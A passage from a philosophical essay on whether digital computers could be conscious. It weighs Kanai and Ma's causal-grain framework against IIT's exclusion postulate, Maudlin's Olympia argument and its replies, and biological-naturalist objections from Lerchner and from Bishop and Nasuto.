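Kanai and Ma make two objections to the analysis. The first is that it takes an outsider's point of view by classifying the system as a digital computer and then treating its hardware elements as the units. The system's own units might be combinations of those elements, such as weighted mixtures of several variables. But under IIT the units need not be the smallest elements, and Marshall and colleagues report that the mismatch remains when they treat gates, registers or processors as single macro units. IIT also requires each macro unit to have causal power of its own,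 and the computer's architecture routes interactions through shared bottlenecks. Kanai and Ma do not identify an alternative set of units that would give the computer the target's structure, so they raise the possibility of such units without showing that they exist.

There is still a good case for calling the systems alike at the grain of the four data registers. If someone changes the simulated value of P between steps, the computer looks up a different row, and the later states change just as they would after the same change to the real P. But someone could also overwrite an entry in the program, and the target system has no corresponding change. Kanai and Ma's definition of realisation requires a one-to-one match between admissible interventions. The computer can meet this requirement if only the data registers are open to intervention, but not if the program is open too. The case therefore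 can't be decided within their framework until someone settles which interventions to admit.

Kanai and Ma's other objection concerns exclusion. They allow that one system might support consciousness at more than one grain, so the simulated system might have an experience whatever IIT assigns to the hardware. They claim only that IIT's conclusion about simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false. The basis for exclusion in experience does seem weaker than IIT requires. Someone may be certain that their own experience has definite limits, but they can't infer from this whether part of their brain supports another experience they are unaware of.

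Exclusion also makes a group's consciousness depend on how its φ compares with that of overlapping groups. Suppose a group of three units has a φ of 2 and a larger group that includes them has a φ of 1.9. Only the smaller group is conscious. If a change to a fourth unit raised the larger group's φ to 2.1, the smaller group would stop being conscious in its own right, even though its own φ was still 2.

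Without exclusion or something like it, there may be far too many minds. A brain minus one neuron has almost the same organisation as the whole brain, and so does the brain minus a different neuron. Pelczar's inner boundaries raised the same difficulty. Albantakis similarly complains that global workspace theory has no principle for deciding whether a smaller workspace inside a larger one is also conscious. Kanai and Ma say they could add a maximisation rule to their framework, but they have not yet chosen one.

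### Machinery that never runs

A theorist who has settled on a grain must still decide whether to count parts that do nothing during the experience. Tim Maudlin's 1989 argument assumes that what a system experiences during a period depends on its physical activity in that period. He describes a machine, Olympia, that uses a very simple mechanism to replay one run of a supposedly conscious program. Olympia would make the same movements whatever the input, so it is not running the program. Maudlin then adds backup machinery that takes over if the input differs from the expected one. The combined machine responds correctly to every input and so appears to run the program, but the backups never move when the input is the expected one.

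We can build a small Olympia for the parity lamp. A rotating cylinder, like the one in a music box, switches the lamp through off, on, off, off and on, which is correct for the stream 01101. Five spare lamp circuits stand by, one for each digit. If a digit differs from the expected one, the spare for that step takes over in the right state. The device is then correct for every stream of up to five digits. On 01101, only the cylinder drives the lamp.

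If someone jams the spare circuits with wedges, the device can no longer respond correctly to every possible input, but nothing that happens during the expected run changes. A theorist who ties consciousness to counterfactual structure seems forced to say that wedges in unused machinery can determine whether there is any experience. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject either that view or the principle that experience depends only on present activity.

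Eric Barnes replied in 1991 that computing requires the right causal history. In an ordinary lamp circuit, the new digit and the cell's old content cause its next content. The cylinder moves the lamp in the same way whatever the digit is. So the two devices differ in what actually happens, even on the expected stream, and adding spare parts doesn't make the cylinder's rotation a calculation. This explains well why the replay is not the original computation, but defenders of counterfactual structure still have to decide what to say about spare parts in a system whose active parts do compute.

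In his 2008 reply, Colin Klein addresses that case by proposing that a system computes when its parts exercise their dispositions, as when a gate responds to a voltage in its usual way. A disposition to respond belongs to the part itself, so machinery for other inputs need not be present. A system can then run a program on some inputs even if it would fail on others. This makes the wedges irrelevant, but it also makes the system's complete behaviour irrelevant, which conflicts with any view that identifies a state by its responses to every possible input.

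Kanai and Ma try to keep counterfactual responses while excluding idle parts. They require the parts that carry those responses to be "load-bearing", meaning they help produce the system's present state. The two-register device passes because it reads and writes its registers at every step. Olympia's idle machinery fails because removing it would not affect the present dynamics. Kanai and Ma present this requirement as following from their definition of intrinsic partitions, but it looks like an additional condition. The definition requires only lawful responses to intervention, and an unjammed spare circuit responds lawfully when a different digit arrives.

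Their removal test may also exclude too much. Many neurons that would respond to a fire alarm are silent when there is no alarm. If removing one of them would leave all present activity unchanged, it fails the test, even though it is an ordinary part of a working brain. The same happens with a state table for the parity lamp. On the stream 000, the device uses only the row for "even so far, input 0". If we remove the unused rows, the lamp stays off whatever the input, so the device no longer computes parity and only replays a single run.

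Kanai and Ma could ask whether a part is active over a longer period, such as a day. But then an experience at noon would depend on whether an alarm rang in the evening. They could instead count a part when its present state affects what follows, even if the part is at rest. A silent neuron can count on this test, because its targets would have behaved differently if it had fired. But an unjammed spare circuit counts too, because the lamp would have behaved differently if the spare had been running. I know of no simple test of idleness that excludes Olympia's spares but keeps a brain's silent neurons.

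IIT accepts the consequence that Maudlin thought absurd. According to Marshall and colleagues, inactive neurons that are able to fire can contribute to experience, but neurons prevented from firing cannot. The wedges would therefore matter if the parts they jam belonged to a complex.

Researchers have begun testing the prediction about silent neurons, but the test faces a difficulty like the one raised by the unfolding argument. Neural activity produces a subject's reports, so preventing silent neurons from firing could not change a report without also changing some activity. If a report did change, a supporter of an activity-based theory could attribute it to that change in activity.

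### Whether any causal organisation is enough

Some critics think that the search for a grain is misguided because computation is never a property of the physical system alone. Alexander Lerchner argued in 2026 that anyone who calls a physical state a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already sorted continuous physics into an alphabet. On this view, only a "mapmaker", an agent who already has experiences, can do such sorting, so computation presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it. Lerchner calls the belief that computation can produce consciousness the abstraction fallacy. Lerchner thinks that giving the program a robot body does not help, because a converter designed by engineers turns the body's sensor signals into numbers, and the program operates only on those numbers.

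Ma and Kanai answer that naming a state differs from identifying it by what it does. Two labellings of the same voltages give the same predictions, so neither can be wrong about the system, but a choice of parts or groups can be. The parity circuits support this reply, because grouping states by the number of 1s is closed in one circuit and not in the other, whatever the states are called. Groupings are therefore not all equally arbitrary, but this doesn't make one of the acceptable groupings the right one for consciousness.

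Lerchner allows that an artificial system with suitable physical dynamics might be conscious. Biological naturalism, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes it, is stricter and requires an organic, living substrate. Biological naturalists think a simulated brain produces no experience, just as a simulated chloroplast produces no glucose. Ma and Kanai reply that making glucose obviously requires the chemistry, but whether consciousness does is the point in dispute. If consciousness does require it, the relevant chemistry is part of the structure that a simulation has to realise, and an ordinary digital computer won't realise it.

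J. Mark Bishop and S. J. Nasuto answer Kanai in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They accept that a mechanism needs no observer, but their first objection is that "the right causal organisation" describes a type, which many physical systems could share. They argue that types are abstract, so someone must still decide which systems belong to this one.

This objection would also show that metabolism exists only relative to a biologist, since "self-maintaining metabolism" describes a type too, shared by yeast, oak trees and people. Bishop and Nasuto do not draw that conclusion. They propose physical identity as the test for consciousness, arguing that a simulated storm is not a storm because it is a different physical process. But two real storms are also different physical processes, made of different air. To count both as storms, we have to say which features they share, as Kanai and Ma have to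 do for minds.

Their second objection is that a computer could share a brain's causal organisation without having anything at stake. A living body keeps itself in existence, and hunger matters to it because it can die. Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. Bishop and Nasuto found no sign of understanding or independent agency in it, and conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because a small culture of neurons also lacks most of a brain's organisation, so a functionalist would expect the same result.

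Bishop and Nasuto draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen to explain what a whole organism adds. Rosen argued that in a living system the activity of the whole produces and repairs each component, a property called closure to efficient causation. They also cite work by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that holds this closure to be all or nothing, so that adding parts to a machine one by one never brings it gradually closer. Bishop and Nasuto take closure to be more than an arrangement of mechanisms, but it concerns which parts produce which, and that sounds like a demanding kind of causal organisation. If someone showed that consciousness depends on closure, Kanai and Ma could add it to the structure that a conscious system must realise.

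Closure alone also can't explain when a person is conscious. People in dreamless sleep still digest food and repair cells, so if closure is all or nothing, it persists while they sleep. Bishop and Nasuto could treat closure as necessary but not sufficient, but then something else has to distinguish the sleeping brain from the waking one. The obvious candidate is a change in how neurons affect one another, and a biological theory, too, has to choose a grain at which to describe that change.
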